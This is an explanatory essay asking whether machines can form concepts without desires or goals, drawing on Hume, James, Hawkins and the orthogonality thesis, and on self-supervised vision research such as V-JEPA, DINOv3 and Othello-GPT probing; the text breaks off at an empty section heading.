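# Whether a machine can form abstractions and concepts from perception without having desires or goals

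## The question and the main answers to it

Concept formation is how a person, an animal or a machine comes to treat many different things as instances of one kind, so that a tabby, a Siamese and a kitten in a drawing all count as cats. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether this requires desires or goals. Some hold that a system can learn what kinds of things the world contains, and reason about them, without either. Others hold that sorting things into kinds depends on the needs or purposes of whoever does the sorting. Machine learning has given the disagreement a practical side, because engineers now build systems that sort images and text very well but have no body to feed or protect.

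### A network that has only watched video

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network to predict part of its data from the rest, without human labels or reward. The network consists of layers of simple numerical units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Engineers might, for example, train a network on thousands of hours of video and nothing else, hiding part of each clip and having the network fill in the gap. A separate training program measures how far the predicted pixels are from the real ones, and the average difference is the loss, *L*. The training program then changes every weight *w* by a small step, −η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the step size and ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. Over millions of clips, these steps improve the predictions.

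Cats and dogs differ in how they look and move, so a network that fills gaps well may come to respond differently to the two. To check, a researcher freezes the network's weights and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a property out of the network's internal activity, on its responses to labelled photographs. If the probe then sorts new photographs correctly, the network's activity already separated cats from dogs before the researcher supplied those words and chose which of its many separations to read out.

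It is hard to identify anything the network wanted. Accuracy is the obvious candidate, but the training program computed the loss outside the network and stopped computing it when training ended. The network also never obtained anything, such as a cat, by producing an output. The engineers wanted a useful model, but their purpose in making the network was not automatically the network's own purpose.

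It also matters whether one credits the network with a representation, an abstraction or a concept. At a minimum, it has a representation of each clip, which is the pattern of internal activity that encodes the clip. An abstraction is a representation that keeps some differences between inputs and discards others. For example, the activity might indicate that a cat is present but stay the same whether the cat is grey or ginger. A concept requires more, because it must both group new cases correctly and support further inference. A system with the concept of a cat can use "this is a cat" to form expectations about how the animal will jump or what it will chase. A successful probe is good evidence of grouping but, by itself, rather poor evidence of inference.

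*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines concept formation in similar terms, as abstracting the "key features" of objects, events and ideas to form categories. Its taxonomy of mental abilities lists concept formation separately from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results of its outputs, and from the executive functions, which it ties to goal-directed behaviour. The separate listing is not evidence that concepts can form without goals, because the taxonomy sorts abilities by what a system can accomplish and leaves the mechanism open. Burnell and colleagues also expect the abilities to overlap and build on one another. The definition does not specify what makes a feature "key". An animal's coat colour, for example, is a key feature for a breeder but useless to a vet setting its broken leg. Much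 of the dispute is about what determines which features are key, and whether anything other than a purpose can do so.

### Training objective, goal and desire

A training objective is the quantity, a loss or a reward, that a training procedure adjusts a network to improve. The network need not represent it. Similarly, a technician calibrating a thermostat turns a screw to close the gap between its reading and that of a good thermometer, but nothing inside the thermostat represents that gap. A goal in the strict sense is an outcome that a system represents and selects its outputs to bring about. A thermostat that switches a boiler on below 20 degrees and off above barely meets this definition, although people sometimes call 20 degrees its goal, because its response to cold is fixed and it has no alternatives to select from.

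A traditional chess program qualifies easily. It contains a test for checkmate, works out which positions its possible moves lead to, and picks the move that scores best. If a programmer reverses the test so that the program wins by losing its king, the same rules and search will pick moves towards that result instead. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat this ability to combine a goal with knowledge of the world as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. They describe a hungry rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. Averaging its two best routes could send it straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. A rat with the combined goal would plan a route through all three, so a goal is more than a stored piece of behaviour.

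Psychologists also have an experimental test for whether an animal represents something as a goal. They let a rat learn where a maze holds water and then move the water. A rat acting on habit keeps going to the old spot. If the rat stops going there after very little training, they take that as evidence that it had represented the water as something to reach.

The rat differs from the chess program in where its goals come from. Nobody typed "cheese" into the rat. Hunger makes cheese worth reaching, and a full stomach makes it worthless. A desire is a goal that is the system's own and that nobody merely handed to it; on some views the system must also feel it. (Abel and Ho use the word more loosely, for states that may never affect behaviour at all.)

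Reinforcement learning tends to blur these distinctions, because its practitioners by convention call the reward function the agent's goal. A reward function assigns a number to each experience, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so as to raise the accumulated total. Even as a way of writing a goal down, this has limits. Abel and Ho report a theorem from earlier work by Abel and others: in finite environments of the standard kind, there are ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward depending only on the current state can express. (A policy here is a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state.)

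Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it leaves the window open or shut. Its owner accepts any routine that leaves exactly one window open. The reward depends only on the present room and the action there. For "open, then shut" to earn more than "open, then open", shutting must earn more than opening in the second room. For "shut, then open" to earn more than "shut, then shut", opening must earn more than shutting in that same room. No reward can meet both conditions, so a reward of this kind can fail to capture the goal it stands for, whatever the trained network represents.

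The meaning of the slogan "no concepts without goals" depends on what "goal" means. If it means a training objective, the slogan is close to a truism about neural networks, because a network's initial random weights stay random unless training adjusts them, and the adjustment has to follow some quantity. This does not imply that the network wants anything.

If "goal" is used in the strict sense, the slogan becomes the substantial claim that anything with concepts also represents outcomes and selects its outputs to bring them about. The video network is a possible counterexample because it is a predictor, a system whose outputs estimate what is or will be the case and are not chosen to bring something about. It would refute the claim if its groupings are real concepts and no goal formed inside it during training, but neither condition is obvious.

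The claim about desire is stronger still, since it means that a system must want things on its own account before it can have any concepts. A chess program with real concepts of a pin and a fork would refute this claim, because a programmer gave it its goal, but it would not refute the claim about goals. People who argue past each other on this subject are often defending one of these claims and attacking another.

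### Judging without wanting

The separation view owes most to David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), which argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act. According to Hume, the understanding either traces abstract relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or learns from experience which objects cause which, and neither supplies an impulse to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with a customer because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts, and the arithmetic alone would not move him to act. Causal knowledge only directs an impulse that the prospect of pleasure or pain has already produced. Hume concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

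Hume's further argument, which matters more for concepts, is that a passion is not a copy of anything. A man's anger no more refers to some other object than his height does, so it can be neither true nor false. Judgements represent things and can be wrong about them. If passions and judgements differ this deeply, then wanting is not part of judging, and a mind without passions could still know things, though it would not act.

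Hume did not go that far himself. In the same section he wrote that it can never concern us to know that one object causes another if we are indifferent to both, so passion may still determine which sums the merchant does. Hume separated passion from what reasoning consists in, but not from what prompts it. He was also writing about motives for action. It is an open question whether his division also applies to forming concepts, which happens before anyone has a judgement to make.

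Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and founder of a research institute, draws a similar division within the brain. His book *A Thousand Brains* assigns perception and abstract thought to the neocortex, the folded sheet that makes up about 70 per cent of the human brain's volume, and basic drives to what he calls the old brain. South China Morning Post's *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence* describes the struggle between the two as a theme that runs through the book.

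In the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins explained that the neocortex consists of about 150,000 columns, each of which learns models of objects, such as what a coffee cup looks like, how it feels, and how it behaves when someone picks it up. The columns constantly predict the next sensation, and a failed prediction reveals where a model needs correcting. "Prediction is not the goal of the model," Hawkins said; he regards it as a property that any such model has. He compared a machine of this kind to a map, which people can use to solve problems but which has no intentions: "It has no desires to live, nothing."

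Hawkins's interviewer objected that a system with no urgency about anything might do nothing. Hawkins largely agreed. He said that a neocortex without motivation might well be useless, and that a complete intelligent system needs some sort of goals as well as a body, physical or virtual. But he denied that goals would appear by themselves once the model was good enough. In his view, the model itself has no goals, so the system that uses it must get them from another source.

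Two parts of Hawkins's own theory complicate his position. He thinks that brains learn models through movement, such as walking through a house or turning a cup over, and in an animal something has to decide where to move. He adds that it may be enough for the object to move instead, in which case the video network could learn this way too. He also thinks the mechanism for learning models evolved in animals that needed to find their way back to food and away from danger. If so, need explains why the mechanism exists, though a mechanism can keep working after the need that produced it has gone.

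The anatomy is also less tidy than the division suggests. The neocortex constantly exchanges signals with older structures such as the thalamus and the basal ganglia, and the basal ganglia are closely involved in learning from reward. Hawkins said he knows about these interactions but still thinks the neocortex can be understood on its own. By his own account, his confidence comes from understanding a machine he was still trying to build. His position is therefore a well-developed hypothesis about brains, but it does not yet demonstrate that a working model of the world can do without drives.

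### Concepts as instruments

The American philosopher and psychologist William James gave the dependence view its best-known form. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he argued that the sheet of paper he was writing on was essentially a surface to write on for a writer, but essentially fuel for someone who needed a fire and had nothing else to burn. The sheet has endless other properties, and James thought that none of its properties is essential except in relation to someone's interests. In his view, concepts are instruments that people use for particular purposes.

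The example strongly supports the view that goals guide the choice between concepts. It gives weaker support to the view that concepts come from goals, because James's fire-lighter already knows that paper burns and may have learned this when he had no wish to burn anything. Others have taken the view further. The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti tied the concepts people form to what they want from things. In the twentieth century, Hubert Dreyfus and John Haugeland doubted that anything can mean something to a system if nothing matters to it.

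In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation* (2026), the computational neuroscientist Gaurav Suri argues that machines need motivation before they can cope with the physical world. His argument sounds like James's but concerns something else. People notice mild hunger and ignore it, while strong hunger sends them out into the cold for food. Suri thinks the common explanation, that hunger produces a feeling of being driven and the feeling produces the action, is probably wrong. The worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, will cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food more readily when it is hungry, and it is hard to believe that it has anything like the human feeling. He suspects that one underlying process produces both the action and, in creatures like us, the feeling. If so, a machine could have motivation without feeling, by selecting the kind of action a situation calls for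 and pursuing it with the right intensity.

That is a claim about acting, and it is weaker than a claim about concepts. A robot might recognise every object in a kitchen and still have no basis for deciding whether to wash up or put out a fire. Suri grants that present AI is very powerful at a wide range of verbal and numerical tasks, but holds that it lacks the kind of motivation he describes. If those tasks require concepts, present AI as he describes it is an example for the separation view. The worm's action is motivated, though the worm presumably has very little in the way of concepts. Neither case contradicts James, who links purposes to the choice of a concept, not to how vigorously one acts.

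### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

Discussions of artificial intelligence often treat the orthogonality thesis as if it had already settled the matter. Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, a final goal being one that the agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine might have no aim except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed some modest exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. He noted that Hume's theory supports the thesis, since it rules out the idea that a clever enough agent would come to hold beliefs that forced good motives on it, but he argued that the thesis could survive even if Hume were wrong.

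Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. Each of those agents has some goal, so the graph does not show that intelligence can exist without one. Similarly, the fact that cars of any speed can come in any colour does not imply that a car could have no colour. A system without a goal would be missing from the graph, rather than at zero on the goal axis. Bostrom does allow for minds so alien that they contain nothing much like human beliefs and desires, but he describes them as systems that someone could build to pursue any given final goal. A proposal such as Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing anything, therefore needs a separate argument.

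His definition of intelligence, roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, adds to the difficulty. Prediction doesn't obviously need a goal. Planning needs at least a destination, although a user can supply it, as when someone types an address into a route planner that has no destination of its own. Because the definition covers both abilities, it can't be used to show whether prediction could exist without planning.

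The thesis also leaves open what an agent's concepts are like. It pairs levels of ability with goals, and two agents at the same level might still sort the world into quite different categories. The sand-counter would need to distinguish sharply between a grain of sand and a fragment of shell. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips might never make that distinction, and could continue to class both as material that contains no steel.

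## How a network forms abstractions from raw data

Self-supervised training, used for the video network described earlier, repeatedly hides part of an example, has the network estimate the hidden part, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Nobody has to label the examples, because the hidden part serves as the correct answer.

For images, engineers usually cut the picture into small square patches and hide many of them. If *M* is the set of hidden positions, *x*ᵢ the true value at position *i* and *x̂*ᵢ the network's estimate, the loss is

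*L* = (1/|*M*|) Σ (*x̂*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)², summed over the positions *i* in *M*.

This is the average squared error over the hidden positions. It leaves out the visible positions, where the network could score well by copying its input.

This formula does not refer to cats, objects or kinds of thing. A network trained on it will represent kinds only if doing so lowers the error, and in a very small case we can calculate by how much.

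### Four pixels

Suppose every image is a row of four pixels and there are two equally common kinds, 1100 (bright on the left) and 0011 (bright on the right). Noise flips each pixel with probability 0.1, so an image of the first kind may become 1000 or 1110. The training program hides the first pixel.

A network that guesses at random is wrong 50% of the time. It does better by copying the second pixel, since the two pixels matched before the noise. Copying fails only if the noise flipped exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

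The network does better still by inferring which kind of image it has. A bright second pixel indicates 1100, as does a dark third or fourth pixel. Each of these three indications is wrong with probability 0.1, so the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The network then predicts the value the first pixel should have in an image of the inferred kind. It errs if it inferred the right kind but noise flipped the hidden pixel, or if it inferred the wrong kind and noise left the hidden pixel unchanged. Its error rate is therefore 0.972 × 0.1 + 0.028 × 0.9, or 12.2%, and no rule does better on these images. Predictions would still be wrong 10% of the time if the kind were known for certain, so inferring the kind removes nearly three-quarters of the avoidable error that copying leaves.

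In a network with a single unit, small changes to the weights are enough to find this rule. The unit computes *c* + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄, where *c* starts at 0.5 and the three weights start at zero, so at first it predicts 0.5 for every image. When the program feeds it a clean 1100, the estimate is too low, and ∂*L*/∂*w*₂ is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −1. With a step size of 0.1, the program raises *w*₂ from 0 to 0.1 and leaves *w*₃ and *w*₄ unchanged because their pixels were dark. After a clean 0011, the estimate is too high, so the program lowers *w*₃ and *w*₄. Over many images and with small steps, the weights settle near 0.28, −0.28 and −0.28, and *c* settles near 0.64. The output, rounded to 0 or 1, then agrees with the majority vote in all eight possible cases.

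The unit's output is about 0.64 both when the visible pixels are 000 and when they are 110. If both images are of the first kind, the noise darkened the second pixel in one and brightened the third pixel in the other. The output preserves the kind of image but discards which pixel the noise changed, so it is an abstraction. The network learns this category because it improves prediction, and it needs no label or reward to do so.

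The saving depends on the images actually coming in two kinds. If each pixel were a separate coin toss, no category would bring the error below 50%. It also depends on what the program hides. Suppose each image had a fifth pixel that lit up at random. It would never help to predict the other four, so unless the program sometimes hid the fifth pixel, the network would gain nothing by representing it. (Whether lowering a loss amounts to having a goal is a separate question.)

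### Predicting a representation instead of pixels

A network trained to predict pixels is penalized for errors it cannot avoid, such as those from the 10% of flipped pixels above. Real video contains many more unpredictable details. *OmniRAS* (2026), a study of video networks for robot-assisted surgery, gives the examples of smoke and glints on instruments. A network trained to reproduce such details uses capacity that could otherwise represent the position and movement of the instruments.

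Joint-embedding methods avoid this by having the network predict a representation of the hidden part. V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, has three components. A context encoder *f* represents the visible part of a clip. A target encoder *f̄* represents the whole clip. A predictor *p* takes the output of the context encoder and estimates what the target encoder computes for the hidden part. The loss is

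*L* = ‖*p*(*f*(visible part)) − *f̄*(whole clip) at the hidden positions‖₁,

where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and the actual numbers. If the target encoder discards the exact shape of a puff of smoke, the predictor no longer has to get that shape right.

The same freedom allows a trivial solution. If both encoders output zero for every clip, the predictor can output zero too, and the loss is zero although the representation is worthless. Engineers call this collapse. V-JEPA's main protection is to use the loss to adjust only the context encoder and the predictor. The training program updates the target encoder separately, by setting each weight *θ̄* to α*θ̄* + (1 − α)*θ*, where *θ* is the matching weight in the context encoder. Since α starts at 0.998, each step initially moves the target encoder only 0.2% of the way towards the context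 encoder. The program therefore cannot lower the loss by making the target easier, and has to get better at predicting an almost fixed target.

This works well in practice but is not guaranteed to work, because constant outputs would still give a loss of zero. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) stopped training after 90,000 of 112,500 scheduled steps because the encoders would have partly collapsed once the updates became very small. Other methods add a term to the loss that penalises a network for giving different images similar representations.

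A moving target also makes the loss hard to interpret. *OmniRAS* points out that the loss can fall because the representations have changed, even if they are no more useful. Researchers therefore judge these networks with probes. Training a probe usually requires labels, even though the network itself was trained without them.

The most recent version in this line, V-JEPA 2.1, also applies a prediction loss at the visible positions. *Human-JEPA* (2026), which builds on it, attributes the network's detailed representations of individual patches to this extra term.

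### The cat neuron

The best-known early evidence that categories can form without labels comes from *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), a study from Google and Stanford. Le, Ranzato and colleagues tested whether a network could develop a face detector from images that nobody had labeled as containing faces. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days.

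The network had to rebuild each image from its own internal activity, and a second term in the loss penalised activity spread over many groups of units. The network therefore had to describe each image with fairly few active groups, which favours units that respond to recurring patterns.

Le and colleagues then tested each unit on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. They tried 20 thresholds per unit, counted an image as a face if the unit's activity exceeded the threshold, and recorded the best accuracy. The best unit reached 81.7%, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. The unit also kept responding when they enlarged or shifted a face or turned the head.

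The popular name for the result, the "cat neuron", comes from a second test, on cat faces. The best unit in that test detected cats, but only weakly. It scored 74.8%, about ten points above always answering "no cat". The best of 100,000 simple filters, each a patch cut from a training image and compared with the test image, scored 67.2%.

Chance alone does not explain why some of the network's many units matched faces or cats. When Le and colleagues ran the same selection on the network before training, the best unit reached only 67.0% for faces and 66.0% for cats. They also removed the training images in which an automatic detector had found a face and trained the network again. The best face unit fell to 72.5%, slightly below the best simple filter. The face detector thus came from seeing faces, as expected if the category forms because it helps to describe the data. Le and colleagues took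 this to suggest that a baby could in principle group faces together from having seen many, without supervision or reward.

People still influenced the result before and after training. They chose what to film and upload to YouTube, where faces and cats are common. The cat neuron learned its response without labels, but the researchers needed labelled images to find it and set its threshold.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) runs a similar test on a more modern network, DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels. It scores each number in the network's representation by how often a picture of a given kind ranks above a picture of something else, where 0.5 is chance. The best number for cats scored 0.780, compared with 0.807 in a network of the same design trained on labelled images. The gap was wider for dogs, at 0.666 and 0.758. Labels improved the detectors, but most formed without them,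 since nine of the twelve broad kinds tested had a number scoring above 0.70 in DINOv2, compared with eleven in the labelled network.

### Reading objects out of DINOv3

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes DINOv2's successor, a much larger network with 6.7 billion weights, trained on images alone. A peer-reviewed version of the work appeared in April 2026.

From each image, the training program cuts two large crops and eight small ones. A student network has to give a crop the same output that a teacher network gives a large crop of the same picture. The teacher, like V-JEPA's target encoder, is a slow average of the student. A small crop might show only a cat's ear while the large crop shows the whole cat, so the student does well if it represents what the two have in common. The program also hides patches and has the student predict the teacher's representation of them.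 The full loss is

*L* = *L*(crops) + *L*(patches) + 0.1 × *L*(spread),

where the last term favours spreading the representations of different images apart. The choice of crops and other image transformations affects which similarities the network learns, but no label enters the loss.

Siméoni and colleagues then froze the network and read categories out of it in several ways. In the simplest, they trained a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of the network's output, to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. It was right 88.4% of the time, while the best comparable network trained on captioned images reached 89.3%. A second linear classifier assigned each patch of a scene to a category such as road or wall. Its regions overlapped with regions people had drawn by 55.9% on average, where 100% would be a perfect match.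 The best caption-trained network scored 42.7%.

A third test used no trained read-out. An algorithm called TokenCut links the patches of a picture according to how similar their representations are, then splits them where the links are weakest into two groups, which should be the main object and the background. On a standard set of photographs, it found an object correctly in 66.1% of images with DINOv3. With two caption-trained networks, it succeeded in only 20.5% and 14.2%, although those networks were slightly better at naming what a picture showed. Captions rarely describe where one object ends and another begins, whereas neighbouring patches of a cat predict one another well. Training on captions seems to have worked less well than training on images alone, at least for finding the boundaries of objects.

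*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) reports that a few directions in the representations of DINOv2 and DINOv3 vary so strongly that they dominate the similarities between image patches. Scaling them down improved object discovery on every dataset tested, but did not change the accuracy of classifiers trained with labels. This is presumably because a trained classifier can learn to ignore those directions, while an algorithm that relies on raw similarity cannot. Supervised classifiers may therefore perform well partly because they learn from the labels what to disregard.

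DINOv3 is also useful outside Meta's own tests. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) compared networks for a competition on labelling outdoor scenes, after further training on the competition's labelled images. A DINOv3 network with 840 million weights scored 74.7%, against 66.1% for a network with 3 billion weights initially trained with labels. The two also differ in design, so the whole gap can't be attributed to DINOv3's initial training without labels.

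Human choices shaped DINOv3 mainly through its data. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2 to group these by similarity and drew a balanced sample of 1.689 billion. They also added images that resembled existing research collections, and used only ImageNet pictures for 10% of the training steps. They did not use the ImageNet labels, but people had collected those pictures to illustrate 1,000 chosen categories.

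In a shorter training run, a network trained on the raw pool scored 84.8% on ImageNet, and one trained on the full mixture scored 87.2%. On a collection of plant and animal species, the scores were 70.1% and 87.0%. A network could learn broad categories from almost any large supply of photographs, but its ability to make fine distinctions between species depended heavily on which photographs the researchers selected.

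The researchers also had to intervene during training because, after about 200,000 steps, the network's representations of individual patches deteriorated even as it got better at classifying whole images. A patch's representation would come to resemble those of unrelated parts of the picture. They added a term that kept the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network. This raised the overlap score for scenes from 50.3% to 55.7% and left ImageNet accuracy at about 88%. The original objective had not preserved object boundaries, and the researchers could measure the damage because they had labelled tests.

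### Expectations about physical events

Sorting pictures is only part of having a concept. Someone who has the concept of a solid object also expects such an object to keep existing when it is hidden behind a screen. Psychologists test this in infants by showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of which is physically impossible. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that it violated the infants' expectations.

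Garrido and colleagues adapted this violation-of-expectation test to V-JEPA. They gave the network the first frames of a video, had it predict the representation of the following frames, and measured the distance between the predicted and actual representations, which they called surprise. For each pair of videos, they counted V-JEPA as correct if its average surprise was higher for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%. They did not train the network further for the test.

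V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real video. VideoMAEv2, a network trained to predict missing pixels, scored only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models were given a different task, identifying in words which of two videos was impossible, and much newer ones now exist, so their scores are weak evidence about what language models in general can do. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 are easier to compare, though they also differed in training data. Their scores support the idea that predicting a representation encourages a network to keep track of objects.

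The averages conceal large differences between physical properties. For a more detailed analysis, Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA on instructional videos and compared them with twenty untrained networks. The properties on which V-JEPA did significantly better were these:

| Property | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
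| Objects move without jumps | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Unsupported objects fall off a platform | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Objects do not change course by themselves | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Hidden objects still exist | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA showed no significant advantage on three further properties in GRASP: that objects keep their colour, that they cannot pass through each other, and that an object moves when another hits it. It also failed the InfLevel tests of gravity and solidity, because these require information from an earlier clip, such as whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time.

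V-JEPA's failures on collisions and solidity in GRASP are more relevant to whether concepts need goals. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the training videos may show too few interactions between objects, or that the network may need a more layered kind of representation. They also suggest that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact. V-JEPA has no input for actions and only predicts what happens in video (engineers have since used its successor, V-JEPA 2, for planning). If the last explanation is right, some physical concepts require action. But the experiment doesn't test it against the others, and a need to act wouldn't show that a system also needs desires or goals.

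The amount of video mattered less than its content. V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property when it was trained on only 128 hours of instructional video, repeated many times. When it was trained only on short clips of simple hand movements, it did little better than chance. Although that dataset is far smaller than the full set of instructional videos, its roughly 200,000 clips of a few seconds each add up to about as much video as the 128 hours, so its size alone probably does not explain the poor result.

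People therefore chose the training videos, and instructional videos are made by people who want to show clearly how to handle things. People also designed the tests and decided which events counted as impossible. On GRASP and InfLevel, Garrido and colleagues chose, for each property, the number of initial frames that gave the highest score. When they used the same number throughout, V-JEPA did somewhat worse but stayed above chance.

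### A child's head camera

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, used recordings from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 31 months. These recordings are much closer to what an infant sees than Instagram photographs and instructional videos are. Orhan and Lake wanted to know whether a network could learn kinds of objects without built-in assumptions about objects, agents or categories, which some psychologists think infants need. Such assumptions are inductive biases, which make a learner prefer some generalisations to others that fit the data equally well. An earlier study of the same recordings, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020), had already found useful visual categories.

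They trained separate networks from scratch on only one child's recordings each, which totalled 194 hours for the first child and about 140 for each of the others. The best-performing method was the original DINO, which matches different crops of one image much as DINOv3 does. They then froze the networks and tested them on nine tasks, including recognising objects and places. On average, the network trained on the first child's recordings did about 70% as well as the same kind of network trained on all of ImageNet, compared with 19% for an untrained network.

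Orhan and Lake also examined how the network arranged images without any read-out. They averaged its representations over the pictures in each ImageNet category and plotted the averages. Dogs fell near other dogs, and birds, vehicles and musical instruments also formed groups. Among the pictures whose representations were closest to that of an elephant, even those that weren't elephants were often other mammals. In an untrained network, the closest pictures mostly just had similar colours.

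These categories were cruder than a child's. The network relied more on the background than the ImageNet-trained network did, perhaps because it had seen the same few objects in the same few rooms. A separate network that filled in the lower half of a picture could continue an object's colour and rough outline, but it drew a dog's legs poorly. However, the recordings from all three children total only about 40 days of waking life, and the networks learned from them without touch or sound. How much additional data alone would help remains an open question.

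Orhan and Lake used labels only in the tests, where they trained at most a single layer on top of the frozen network. The children helped shape the training data through their own behaviour. A child who turns towards a toy, walks over to it and picks it up gives the camera a long, close view from several sides. Orhan and Lake note that the child had thus already partly structured what the network received. So although the network had no desires, a child's desires had helped to select the images it learned from.

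That help does not seem to have been essential for broad categories. A network trained on 200 hours of short YouTube clips did 75% as well as the ImageNet-trained network, slightly better than any of the networks trained on the children's recordings. But people had also aimed those cameras at things they thought worth filming. Separating the two influences would require video from a camera that nobody aimed, such as one drifting on a river.

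## Whether the learned features amount to concepts

The networks described so far grouped cats together and, to some extent, predicted that hidden objects would persist. For such features to count as concepts, the network also has to use them, including on examples it wasn't trained on.

Researchers can use three tests to check whether a learned feature amounts to a concept. In a read-out test, they train a probe to recover the feature from the network's activity. In an intervention test, they change the feature while the network is running and see whether the output changes as expected for that concept. In a transfer test, they give the network cases or tasks unlike those in its training and see whether it still uses the feature.

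### What the tests can show

A successful probe shows that the activity contains some information. The network may not use that information, and it may not even have worked it out, because the input can give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which simple features of the input reach by themselves, and a ceiling, which is the best score the full input allows:

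share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg applied this to an earlier claim that the language model Llama-2 represents the locations of places. Fragments of two to four characters from a place's name already predict 61% of the variation in coordinates worldwide, presumably because names within a region resemble one another. The published probes recovered 63–77% of the remaining variation, which supports the claim. For places within New York City, however, the probes did no better than the fragments, so they are not evidence that Llama-2 represents locations within the city, although it may.

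An intervention can show that the network uses a feature if the change in output is specific. Disturbing a network's activity strongly enough will change its output, whatever the disturbed part represents. If researchers strengthen a "cat" feature and a language model starts writing about whiskers and mice, that is much better evidence than if its text merely becomes odd. Even then, the result applies only to the task they tested.

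Transfer is closest to the ordinary idea of having a concept, since a child who knows what cats are can recognise one in a drawing. It is also the hardest result to interpret. The new cases may have resembled the old ones more than the researchers realised, and a network that fails may have a concept it didn't draw on. Researchers also have to decide which concept to test for, and a network may sort the world quite well along other lines. (Whether a feature that passes every test means anything to the network is a further question.)

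### Othello-GPT

Othello is a game for two players on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, and the player with more discs at the end wins. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves before it. Its vocabulary was 60 symbols, one for each square where players can place a disc. The researchers did not build in the fact that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all. A program generated the 20 million training games by picking legal moves at random, so no move was chosen in order to win. The loss for each move was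 −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next move. Because the games were random, the network could lower this loss only by moving probability from illegal moves to legal ones and matching how often each legal move occurs.

After training, the move Othello-GPT rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games do not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

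They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time. Adding one layer to the probes cut the error rate to 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

For the intervention, they froze the network and changed its activity *x* in small steps,

*x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where α is the step size and *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from an altered board, such as one with a black disc on E6 where there had been a white one. If the network uses this pattern to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Without the intervention, the average was 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was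 one that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06. The network can't have memorised responses to those boards, so this is also a modest case of transfer.

Li and colleagues trained another copy on about 110,000 championship games, whose players presumably wanted to win. It predicted illegal moves more often (5.17%), and the best probes misclassified 9.4% of the board squares. This is weak evidence about the effect of goals, because the random set was more than a hundred times larger. Still, the players' goals affected what the network learned, even though it had no goal of winning itself. The network trained on random games depended mainly on the discs that made a move legal, while the championship network also depended on many others, as one would expect if good moves depend on the whole position.

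### "Mine" and "yours"

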